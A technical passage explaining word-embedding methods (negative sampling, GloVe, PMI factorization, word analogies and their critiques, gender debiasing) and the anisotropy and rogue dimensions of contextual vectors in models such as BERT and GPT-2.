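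In its original form, skip-gram used softmax to estimate which words occur within a few positions of a given word. This has the same bottleneck as the 2003 network, because softmax needs a score for every word in the vocabulary. Negative sampling replaces it with a yes-or-no question about a pair of words: does the pair come from the text, or is the context word a random one? For each real pair (w, c), the program draws k random context words c₁ to c_k, and training tries to maximize

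log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · c₁) + … + log σ(−w · c_k)

Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), each term is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The program computes k + 1 inner products per pair instead of hundreds of thousands. Mikolov and colleagues found that a k of 5 to 20 is useful for small collections of text, and that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones.

Each gradient step moves w toward c and away from the random context vectors, as in the earlier example with the row for "cat". It also moves c toward w and the random context vectors away from w.

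The method needs random words because training would otherwise have a trivial solution, as Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained*. Training could make all the vectors identical and long enough for every inner product to be about 40. Every real pair would then get a probability of practically 1, and the vectors would contain no information about the words.

They also suggest a reason for having two tables. Words seldom occur near themselves, so the pair (dog, dog) should get a low probability. With a single table, the pair's inner product would be v · v, the squared length of the vector for dog. A squared length is never negative, so the probability could not fall below one half.

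Very common words cause a separate problem, because "the" occurs near almost everything. If a word makes up a share f of the text, word2vec discards each of its occurrences with probability

1 − √(t / f)

where t is typically around 0.00001. A word that makes up 5 percent of the text loses about 98.6 percent of its occurrences, and a word rarer than t loses none. On a billion words of news, this cut the training time with k = 5 from 38 minutes to 14, and accuracy on a test of word analogies was 60 percent instead of 59. The random words are also flatter in frequency than the text. The program draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another comes up only 1,000 times as often. Mikolov and colleagues chose this power because it worked best in their experiments.

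Much of word2vec consists of choices like these. Goldberg and Levy write at the end of their note that they "don't really know" why it produces good word representations.

### GloVe

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) instead fits vectors to a table of co-occurrence counts. It is based on the idea that ratios of co-occurrence probabilities are more informative than the probabilities themselves. In a text of 6 billion words, "solid" is 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" is only 0.085 times as likely. The ratios are close to 1 for "water", which goes with both, and "fashion", which goes with neither. Differences between logarithms correspond to ratios, so GloVe trains the vectors to satisfy w_i · c_j + b_i + b_j ≈ log X_ij, where X_ij counts how often word j occurs near word i and each b is a number learned for one word. Training minimizes the squared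 errors, each multiplied by a weight of (X_ij/100)^(3/4), or by 1 if the count is 100 or more. A pair that occurs ten times gets a weight of 0.18. Pairs that never occur, which make up 75 to 95 percent of the table, get a weight of 0 and are skipped.

### The table that skip-gram approximates

Later in 2014 the same two researchers who had written the note on word2vec answered part of their own question. Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram is also fitting a table of co-occurrence statistics, although it never builds one. The table contains pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which linguists had been using to measure word association long before:

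PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

P(i, j) is the share of word–context pairs in the text that consist of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the shares that contain i and j respectively. If the words were independent, P(i, j) would equal P(i) P(j) and the PMI would be 0. The PMI is positive if the words occur together more often than that and negative if they occur together less often.

The proof is short. Take a single pair and write x for its inner product w · c. Real examples of the pair turn up in proportion to P(w, c), and random ones in proportion to k P(w) P(c), assuming that the program draws random words by their plain frequency. The pair's contribution to the objective is then

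P(w, c) log σ(x) + k P(w) P(c) log σ(−x)

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), so the maximum is where P(w, c) σ(−x) = k P(w) P(c) σ(x). Because σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives eˣ = P(w, c) / (k P(w) P(c)), and taking logarithms gives

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Suppose that P(i) = 0.02, P(j) = 0.01 and P(i, j) = 0.001. If the words were independent, P(i, j) would be 0.0002, so the pair occurs five times as often as expected by chance. Its PMI is ln 5, or about 1.61. With k = 5, the target inner product is ln 5 − ln 5 = 0, so the word vector and the context vector should be orthogonal.

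This result also follows without the formula. With five random words for every real one, random examples of the pair occur at a rate of 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001, the same as real examples. The best estimate of the probability that an example is real is therefore one half, which corresponds to a dot product of 0 because σ(0) is one half. So a word vector and a context vector can be at right angles even when the words are related. For independent words, the target dot product would be −1.61.

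The formula also helps explain why similar words get similar vectors. If "cat" and "dog" had the same PMI with every context word, their vectors would need the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, the vectors for "cat" and "dog" would then have to be identical.

GloVe's target is closely related to PMI. If its b values equaled the logarithms of the words' overall frequencies, subtracting them from log X_ij would leave the PMI plus a constant. Training can produce other values, so the match need not be exact.

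### What a limited dimension discards

Levy and Goldberg's proof assumes that training can set each inner product independently of the others. In general, this would require about as many dimensions as there are words. Their experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words, drawn from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, so the PMI table has almost 36 billion cells. With d = 1,000, the two embedding tables together contain 379 million numbers, about 1 percent as many. Most pairs of words also never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity, which no inner product of finite vectors can equal.

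The vectors cannot fit every pair exactly, and the objective determines which pairs have larger errors. In skip-gram, an error on a pair adds more to the loss if the pair comes up often, either in the text or among the random examples. Skip-gram therefore fits common pairs fairly accurately and rare ones less accurately. The SVD used in LSA, by contrast, gives every cell of the table the same weight.

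Levy and Goldberg measured how far the trained vectors were from the best possible value of the objective. With k = 1, skip-gram missed it by 31.4 percent at 100 dimensions, 29.4 percent at 500 and 7.4 percent at 1,000. They also tried the uncompressed PMI table, after subtracting log k and setting all negative values to 0, and it came within 0.0001 percent of the optimum. If a better value of the objective meant better vectors, the uncompressed table should have scored much higher than skip-gram on tests of word meaning.

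| Method | Word similarity (WordSim353) | Word similarity (MEN) | Grammatical analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed table | 0.687 | 0.721 | 46.6% |
| The same table reduced by SVD | 0.691 | 0.735 | 44.8% |
| Skip-gram | 0.666 | 0.716 | 62.7% |

The similarity scores are correlations with human ratings, and each score is the best of three values of k. The methods score about the same on similarity. Skip-gram scores much higher on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", even though it is much further from its own optimum. Levy and Goldberg suspect that such questions depend on very common words like "the" and "many", which skip-gram's weighting favors. This is plausible, but they did not isolate the effect of the weighting.

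### Which patterns training keeps

The 2014 result identifies the ideal table but not which compressed version of it gradient descent will find. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows that the SVD of plain PMI predicts this version badly. The SVD gives the closest table of limited rank in terms of squared error, so it uses most of its limited capacity to fit the most extreme PMI values, which belong to pairs that hardly ever occur together.

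Karkada and colleagues simplified the training objective first and only then looked for its solution. Near x = 0,

log σ(x) ≈ −log 2 + x/2 − x²/8

With this approximation and k = 1, the best inner product for a pair is no longer its PMI but

M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)] / ½ [P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)]

For the pair in the example above, M* is 0.0008/0.0006, or about 1.33, compared with a PMI of 1.61. The two measures are almost equal for weak associations. But for a pair that never occurs, PMI is minus infinity while M* is only −2, so rare pairs can no longer dominate the fit.

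They made two further changes, using a single table for words and contexts and weighting the examples so that every pair counts equally. Training then minimizes the sum of squared differences between the inner products and M*, and this problem has an exact solution. Since M* is symmetric, one can write it as a sum of patterns,

M*(i, j) = λ₁ v₁(i) v₁(j) + λ₂ v₂(i) v₂(j) + …

Each v is an eigenvector of M*, with one value for every word, and its eigenvalue λ measures the strength of the pattern. The best table with d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues and discards the others. Word i gets the vector

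(√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i))

or any rotation of it, provided that all the words rotate together.

The analysis also covers the path to this solution. If the vectors start out very small, the patterns appear one after another, strongest first. Each one stays near zero for a while, grows quickly and then levels off, after a time of roughly

(1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

where s² is its initial size. With s² at one millionth, a pattern with λ = 10 takes 1.6 units of time and one with λ = 1 takes 13.8. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as choosing a smaller d. For random starting values the derivation drops some terms that become small, and Karkada and colleagues leave a fully rigorous proof to future work.

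They compared the theory with real word2vec on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and d = 200.

| Source of the vectors | Analogies | Word similarity (MEN) |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified training | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| M*, reduced directly | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| PMI with negative values set to 0, reduced directly | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| PMI, reduced directly | 8.4% | 0.448 |

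The vectors from M* come close to word2vec without any training. Computing them took about 10 minutes on a home graphics card. The simplified training used a single table, so Goldberg and Levy's objection to using one seems to matter little in practice.

The top principal components of the trained vectors match recognizable topics that are common on Wikipedia. The words closest to the first component are names from biographies, such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". The second is closest to "government" and "council", and the third to "adjacent" and "located". A component around the eleventh still has a clear military theme. The words closest to the hundredth include "northern", "worker" and "laid", which have no obvious connection.

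Levy and Goldberg described a target that vectors of limited dimension cannot reach. Karkada and colleagues use only the co-occurrence statistics and the training settings to describe what such vectors learn instead, and in what order. Their description matches word2vec closely but not exactly. When they tested their simplifications separately, approximating the objective hardly affected the course of training. Weighting all word pairs equally kept the learned patterns cleanly separate, whereas in ordinary word2vec the patterns mix slightly as they grow.

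M* also contains only pairwise word statistics, while a language model learns from longer sequences. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops a related analysis for language models, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) starts from M* to explain why some concepts lie on circles and other curves.

### Two routes to similar spaces, with arbitrary axes

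Prediction and counting are closely related ways of building an embedding space. Skip-gram trains on one pair of words at a time, but its overall objective depends only on how often each pair occurs. How the counts are weighted still matters a great deal, as the gap between 8.4 and 66.3 percent shows. Poor weighting may also explain why the fixed vectors failed in 2003, but Bengio and colleagues give too little detail to tell.

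Neither route gives the axes a meaning. In skip-gram, rotating both tables in the same way leaves every w · c unchanged, so the objective has the same value for any rotation of the axes. The same is true of the 2003 network, because the rows of C go straight into matrices that can undo a rotation. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) makes this explicit for vectors computed from co-occurrence ratios, where any set of perpendicular axes of length 1 will do. The leading eigenvectors of M* do depend on the text, and some of them match recognizable topics. But they are directions in the space, and a trained table usually spreads each one over many coordinates, so one has to compute the principal components to find them.

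Skip-gram's objective leaves even more undetermined when word vectors and context vectors are kept in separate tables. Suppose the word vectors for "cat" and "car" are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which are at right angles. Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving it in every context vector changes no inner product between a word and a context, so the objective stays the same. But the cosine between "cat" and "car" drops from 0 to −0.58. Training that starts from small values tends to keep the two tables on a similar scale, which makes such uneven solutions unlikely. The cosines between word vectors therefore depend on how training proceeds as well as on the objective.

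## Word analogies and the dispute over them, 2013 to 2025

Analogy questions such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest" became a standard test of word vectors because of an unexpected result from 2013. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Skip-gram learns only which pairs of words occur together, and its objective does not require this arithmetic to work.

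Researchers call the difference between two word vectors an offset. Rearranging the example gives

woman − man ≈ queen − king

so the offset from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the one from "king" to "queen", and the four words form a parallelogram. This suggested that an embedding space represents each relation, such as a change of gender or tense, as a constant offset that applies to every pair of words.

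### The test and its scores

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, built a benchmark on this idea. Each question gives a pair of words, a and a*, and a third word b, and asks for the word b* that completes the analogy. The program computes

x = a* − a + b

and answers with the word whose vector has the highest cosine with x, leaving a, a* and b out of the search. In the example, a is "man", a* is "woman" and b is "king".

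The benchmark has 8,869 semantic questions, on relations like country and currency, and 10,675 grammatical ones, on pairs like "think" and "thinking". Mikolov and colleagues wrote 14 lists of word pairs by hand and combined the pairs into questions. A list of 68 American cities and their states, for example, produced about 2,500 questions. Only the expected word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong. With vocabularies of up to a million words, random guessing would score close to zero.

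After training on the same 320 million words, skip-gram answered 55 percent of the semantic questions correctly, compared with 23 percent for a network of the kind Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2003. The gap was smaller on the grammatical questions, 59 percent to 53. The best model, a skip-gram with 1,000 dimensions trained on 6 billion words, scored 65.6 percent overall. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised the accuracy of the best models by about ten percentage points, which suggests that a single pair gives a noisy estimate of the offset.

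### Allowing the input words

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, let the search return a, a* and b. The nearest word to x was then b in 93 percent of cases and a* in 5 percent. Adding the offset therefore usually leads back to the starting word, b, and the correct answer appears only because the program excludes that word.

Linzen also tried methods that ignore or reverse the offset. Choosing the nearest neighbor of b answered 70 percent of the plural questions correctly, and moving in the opposite direction from the offset still answered 45 percent. A noun and its plural are so close together that these questions are a poor test of the offset. Across all categories, the nearest-neighbor method scored about 24 percent and the full method 60 percent, so the offset does improve accuracy.

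Another problem is that accuracy depends on the direction of the question. The offset from state to city is the offset from city to state with its sign changed, so a test of consistent offsets should give similar scores in both directions. But accuracy fell from 69 percent to 17 percent when the questions asked for the city instead of the state. This may be because a state has many cities, but accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90 percent to 53 percent, even though each country in those questions has only one capital.

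Excluding the input words also makes some questions impossible. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) gives the example "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the program cannot answer "white" because it is an input word. The paper also reports that accuracy falls as the target word gets farther from the input words. It suggests that, without the exclusion, the program returns the starting word because offsets are usually too small to reach another word.

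Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, reject this explanation, because they found offsets to be about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is the angle between them. Suppose all word vectors have length 1, and write o_a for a* − a and o_b for b* − b. Then x = b + o_a, and x is closer to b* than to b only if

o_a · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side is half the squared length of o_b. If the two offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must therefore exceed 0.5, so the angle must be less than 60 degrees. In the widely used word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Fournier and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.3 for grammatical endings and less for other kinds of relation. At such angles, the starting word is normally closer to the predicted point than the correct answer is, however long the offsets are.

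### Doctors, nurses and homemakers

The exclusion matters most when one of the input words would be a good answer. Researchers and journalists had often used analogies like "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" to show that word vectors absorb sexist stereotypes. In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) repeated several of these analogies on the Google News vectors, with and without the exclusion.

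| Question | Input words excluded | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man is to doctor as woman is to … | gynecologist | doctor |
| he is to doctor as she is to … | nurse | doctor |
| man is to computer programmer as woman is to … | homemaker | computer programmer |

The usual program cannot return an input word, so its failure to answer "doctor" is not evidence of bias. The right-hand column does not show that the vectors are free of bias either. Allowing input words lowered accuracy on the 2013 benchmark from 74 percent to 21 percent, mostly because the program kept repeating one of them regardless of the question.

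Nissim and colleagues also show how much results depend on what researchers ask and report. In the first version of a 2019 paper, Thomas Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered their words in the wrong order, so they reported that black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police. The program had paired Caucasian with criminal and black with police. They corrected this in later versions, but when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the analogies in the last version, one of the reported answers had an average rank of 7,172 among the candidates. Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases, but they think analogies are a poor way to detect them.

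### Measuring the offsets directly

A flawed test does not prove that the regularity is absent, so Fournier and colleagues compared offsets with one another, using 40 relations with about 50 word pairs each. But parallel offsets could show only that the space separates countries from capitals. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing.

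To rule this out, they shuffled the pairs within each relation and checked whether the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that the cosine between two true offsets, picked at random, is higher than the cosine between two shuffled ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the averages for the Google News vectors:

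| Type of relation | Example | Mean cosine, true pairs | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | home, homeless | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Facts about the world | Athens, Greece | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations | sofa, couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The original claim holds up well for grammatical endings and moderately for word formation. For facts about the world, most of the parallelism remains after shuffling the word pairs, so much of the effect in the famous capital-city examples comes from the separation between countries and cities. Results for synonyms, antonyms and similar relations are barely above chance.

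Measuring pairing consistency directly can also reverse a ranking based on correct answers. Numberbatch, a set of vectors that draws on a database of general knowledge, correctly answered only 36 percent of the standard questions about grammatical endings, compared with 69 percent for word2vec. But its pairing consistency on those questions was 0.924, the highest of the six sets of vectors compared.

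### The paraphrase argument

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) try to explain why word analogies hold, even imperfectly, using the table of PMI values that skip-gram approximates. They say that "king" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" are distributed like the words found where "man" and "royal" occur together. Two pairs can paraphrase each other in the same sense, and the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" requires that "queen" with "man" paraphrases "king" with "woman".

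From the definition of PMI, one can show that for every context word c,

PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ

The last three terms are the errors. The paraphrase error is

ρ(c) = log [ P(c | queen, man) / P(c | king, woman) ]

and it is close to 0 if the two pairs occur in similar company. The other two terms measure dependence within the pairs. τ is PMI(king, woman) − PMI(queen, man), and σ(c) is the same difference, computed only from text in which c is nearby. If "king" and "woman" attract each other as strongly as "queen" and "man" do, both terms vanish. The log k that separates skip-gram's target from PMI cancels, because each side of the analogy has two words.

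The equation is exact for complete rows of the PMI table. To extend it to vectors with a few hundred dimensions, Allen and Hospedales have to assume that compression roughly preserves sums. They identify the condition a text must meet for the parallelogram to appear, but they don't explain why ordinary language would meet it or how many dimensions a given analogy needs.

### Words as lists of attributes

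*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), by Daniel Korchinski and colleagues, derives linear analogies from a simple model of language in which a word's meaning is a list of attributes, an idea taken from psychology. Some earlier theories had instead assumed that meanings spread evenly in all directions. That would give the PMI table many equal eigenvalues, but in real text the eigenvalues vary widely.

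In the model, each word has d attributes, such as royal or not royal, each with a value of +1 or −1. Each attribute affects word co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, both values of an attribute are equally common. Then the ratio M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)), whose logarithm is the PMI, is a product with one factor per attribute. The factor is 1 + s if the two words share the attribute's value and 1 − s if they differ, where s is the attribute's strength.

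Take two attributes, royalty with strength 0.6 and gender with strength 0.2, and four words:

| Word | Royalty r | Gender g |
|---|---|---|
| king | +1 | −1 |
| queen | +1 | +1 |
| man | −1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | +1 |

"King" and "queen" share royalty but differ in gender, so M = 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28, and they occur together more often than chance would predict. For "king" and "man", M = 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For two words with attributes (r, g) and (r′, g′),

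PMI = −0.24 + 0.69 r r′ + 0.20 g g′

The constant is the same for every pair, so it does not distinguish between words. The vectors (√0.69 r, √0.20 g) reproduce the rest exactly:

- king = (0.83, −0.45) and queen = (0.83, 0.45)
- man = (−0.83, −0.45) and woman = (−0.83, 0.45)

These four points form a rectangle, and king − man + woman equals (0.83, 0.45), the vector for "queen". With more attributes the rectangle becomes a box in d dimensions, and every analogy that changes one attribute still holds exactly.

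Building vectors from M itself gives a different result. Multiplying out the two factors produces an extra term:

M = 1 + 0.6 r r′ + 0.2 g g′ + 0.12 (r g)(r′ g′)

The last term adds a coordinate of √0.12 r g, or 0.35 r g, which is positive for "queen" and "man" and negative for "king" and "woman". On this coordinate, king − man + woman is −1.04, while "queen" is +0.35. Across all coordinates, the result is closer to "king" (1.13) than to "queen" (1.39), so the analogy fails unless the program excludes the input words.

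The model accounts for several observations about real word vectors. The strongest patterns in M correspond to recognizable meanings, as royalty and gender do here. Analogies improve as the vectors gain dimensions and then level off, because each new dimension can add an attribute until none are left. Vectors built from log M do better than vectors built from M, because taking the logarithm removes the product terms. Discarding the weaker patterns of M would not reliably remove these terms, because they can be stronger than some attributes. For example, two attributes with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 have a product term of 0.72, which would be kept ahead of an attribute with a strength of 0.2.

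The fourth observation comes from Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues, who found in 2020 that an analogy survives even after they removed from the training text every co-occurrence of the pairs that exemplify it, such as "king" with "queen" and "actor" with "actress". In the model, each word has exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender, so removing all the gender pairs changes only one cell in each row of the table. With 8 attributes, there are 256 words, and the removal changes 256 of the table's 65,536 cells. "King" still occurs more often with all the other masculine words, and "queen" with the feminine ones. The eigenvalue of an attribute grows in proportion to the number of words, while the disturbance from the removal grows at most with the square root of that number, so in a large vocabulary the vectors hardly move.

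Korchinski and colleagues checked these predictions on a table of 10,000 words from Wikipedia. Vectors from log M scored higher on the 2013 benchmark than vectors from M, and deleting the cells for the tested pairs reduced accuracy only slightly. No real language has a word for every combination of attributes, but analogies can work even when many words are missing. In a simulation with 12 attributes, they still worked very well after the researchers added noise and kept only 15 percent of the possible words, as long as the vectors had at least 12 dimensions.

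The model still simplifies a great deal. It doesn't account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", or for attributes that apply only within a category. Without noise, it also makes all offsets for an attribute exactly parallel, whereas Fournier and colleagues found that even for grammatical endings, the average cosine was at most 0.357 in all six sets of vectors. The model is best read as describing the regular component that real offsets share.

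### Removing a gender direction

If gender were a single independent attribute, deleting one direction would remove all information about gender from the space, and "king" and "queen" would become identical. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, tried something close to this on the Google News vectors to remove stereotypes while keeping the gender of words like "queen".

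Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the offsets of different gender pairs are not parallel, partly because "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. They took ten pairs, including "she" and "he", and computed the first principal component of the ten differences. This direction, g, accounted for most of the variation among them. On the simpler axis from "he" to "she", the occupations at the female end included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those at the male end included "maestro" and "skipper". The occupations' positions on this axis correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped they are. This evidence of bias does not depend on excluding any input words.

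To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted from each supposedly neutral word its component along g and rescaled the result to length 1. They then adjusted pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that the two words differ only along g. After both steps, a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to "grandmother" and "grandfather".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the bias was still there. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and clustered the altered vectors for those words into two groups. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before the alteration. A classifier they trained on 1,000 strongly biased words correctly predicted the original bias of 88.9 percent of 4,000 others. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than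 to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

A rough calculation shows why so little changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues had found that the cosine between an occupation and g averages about 0.08 in absolute value. For two occupations with this value, g contributes only 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.006, to the cosine between them, so deleting it barely changes most similarities between neutral words. The direction measures a word's association with gender well, but it does not contain all the information about gender in the space.

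Reserving an axis for gender during training did not remove the bias either. In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues changed GloVe's training so that gender information would collect in the last coordinate, which users could then drop. When Gonen and Goldberg repeated their tests on the remaining coordinates, the clusters matched the original bias for 85.6 percent of the words, and the classifier was right for 96.5 percent.

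These tests may partly detect differences in subject matter. The most biased words included "bra" and "petite" on the female side and "rookie" and "training camp" on the male side, so a classifier could do well by distinguishing clothing from sport. Subject matter and stereotype are hard to separate because a stereotype is itself a correlation between gender and other subjects. A program that sorts job applications could still pick up the same correlations from the altered vectors after the gender direction has been removed.

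## Vectors that depend on context, from 2018

Word2vec and GloVe store one fixed vector for each word. The language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, from 2018 and 2019, made it standard to represent words by activations, which depend on the context. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* describes this as a move from functions that take a single word to functions that take a whole text and return one vector for each position.

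ELMo processed text in both directions with a two-layer recurrent network, a more elaborate relative of Elman's. BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, and their most studied versions have 12 layers and 768 dimensions. BERT's attention covers the words on both sides of a position, while GPT-2's covers only the position itself and those before it.

In such a model, each occurrence of a word has its own point in each layer, so the word corresponds to a cloud of points per layer rather than a single point. Researchers therefore had to find out how widely these clouds spread and what the differences between their points mean.

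### How far a word's vectors spread

One possibility was that the models simply choose among a few fixed vectors, one for each dictionary sense of a word. To test this, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared the vectors of the same word in different sentences, such as "dog" in a sentence about a panda dog on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. The main measure is self-similarity. For a word with n occurrences and vectors h₁ to h_n at some layer, it is the average cosine over all pairs of different occurrences:

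SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) × Σ cos(h_j, h_k), for all j ≠ k

If context has no effect, all the vectors are identical and the self-similarity is 1.

A high self-similarity doesn't always mean that context has little effect on a word's vector. If a word's self-similarity is 0.95 but the average cosine between random words is 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than unrelated words are. This crowding of vectors into a few directions is called anisotropy. It was severe in GPT-2, where the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh therefore computed this average for each layer and subtracted it from the self-similarity.

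After the correction, self-similarity generally fell from lower to upper layers in all three models. In GPT-2's last layer it was close to 0, so the vectors for two occurrences of "dog" were hardly more alike than those for "dog" and a random word. Words like "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, although they are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is, so the variety of a word's contexts seems to matter more than its number of senses. Ethayarajh also found that, after a similar correction, the first principal component of a word's vectors accounts for less than 5 percent of their variance on average. This suggests that the models do not just switch between a few fixed vectors for each word.

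In ELMo, the vectors for words in the same sentence became more alike in the upper layers. In BERT, they became less alike but stayed more similar than those of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than those of randomly chosen words in most layers.

Contextual vectors can also be used to make good fixed ones. To get a single vector for each word, Ethayarajh took the first principal component of the word's vectors from different contexts in BERT's first layer. The resulting vectors scored higher than GloVe vectors on seven of nine tests of similarity, analogy and categorization.

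### A few coordinates that dominate the cosine

An average cosine near 1 seems to mean that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, showed that a handful of coordinates caused most of this effect. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate,

cos(v, w) = v₁w₁/(|v||w|) + v₂w₂/(|v||w|) + … + v_d w_d/(|v||w|)

so one can average each term over many pairs and see how much of the total it supplies. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. With 768 coordinates, an equal share would be 0.13 percent. The table gives the most anisotropic layer of each transformer, with two sets of fixed word vectors for comparison.

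| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share of the top coordinate | Share of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

These coordinates, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions, have values far from zero. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

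The vectors for cat, dog and car from the first section show what such a coordinate does. Suppose every vector gains a third coordinate of 5, so that cat is (0.8, 0.6, 5), dog is (0.6, 0.8, 5) and car is (−0.6, 0.8, 5). The inner product of cat and car rises from 0 to 25, and each squared length rises from 1 to 26. The cosine of cat and car therefore rises from 0 to 25/26, or 0.96, and the cosine of cat and dog rises from 0.96 to 25.96/26, or 0.998. The third coordinate carries no information about the words, but it reduces the gap between the two cosines from 0.96 to 0.04. Subtracting the average cosine, as Ethayarajh did, would not restore the gap.

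In this example the large coordinate is constant, so cat is still closer to dog than to car. A large coordinate that varies from token to token can also change which pairs are most similar. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by removing the top coordinates, recomputing the cosines, and measuring how much of the variance in the original cosines the new ones explained. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained only 4.6 percent after one coordinate was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 81.9 percent after one was removed and 23.2 percent after three. For word2vec, they still explained 98.8 percent after five.

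The rogue dimensions affected the models' predictions much less than they affected cosine similarity. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The values of these dimensions often depended on whether a token was a period or came first in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

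One remedy is to standardize the vectors. For each coordinate, one subtracts the mean μ over many tokens and divides by the standard deviation σ:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Every coordinate then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so none dominates because of its scale. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. After standardizing, cosines agreed better with human ratings of word similarity in nearly every layer; the exceptions were the early layers of BERT. The last layers did about as well as the middle ones, although earlier studies had suggested that the last layers lose information about word meaning.

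When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's 2019 measurements without the top five coordinates, the average cosine similarity between random tokens was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model. Self-similarity was consistently high, even in the last layers. Context does change the vectors, but word identity seemed to nearly disappear in GPT-2's upper layers largely because the 2019 measurements used cosine similarity on unscaled coordinates.

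Researchers still take precautions against rogue dimensions. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), McCoy, Soulos and colleagues standardized the activations of seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b, Qwen3-14b and GPT-OSS-20b, before analyzing them. They did not measure how strongly rogue dimensions affect cosines in these models, so the shares found in 2021 may not hold for them. But standardizing takes little compute, and a raw cosine between activations is hard to interpret without it.

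### Parse trees as distances

A distance computed from all of two vectors' coordinates mixes everything the vectors represent, such as meaning, position and grammar. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a part of the space where distance measures only grammar.

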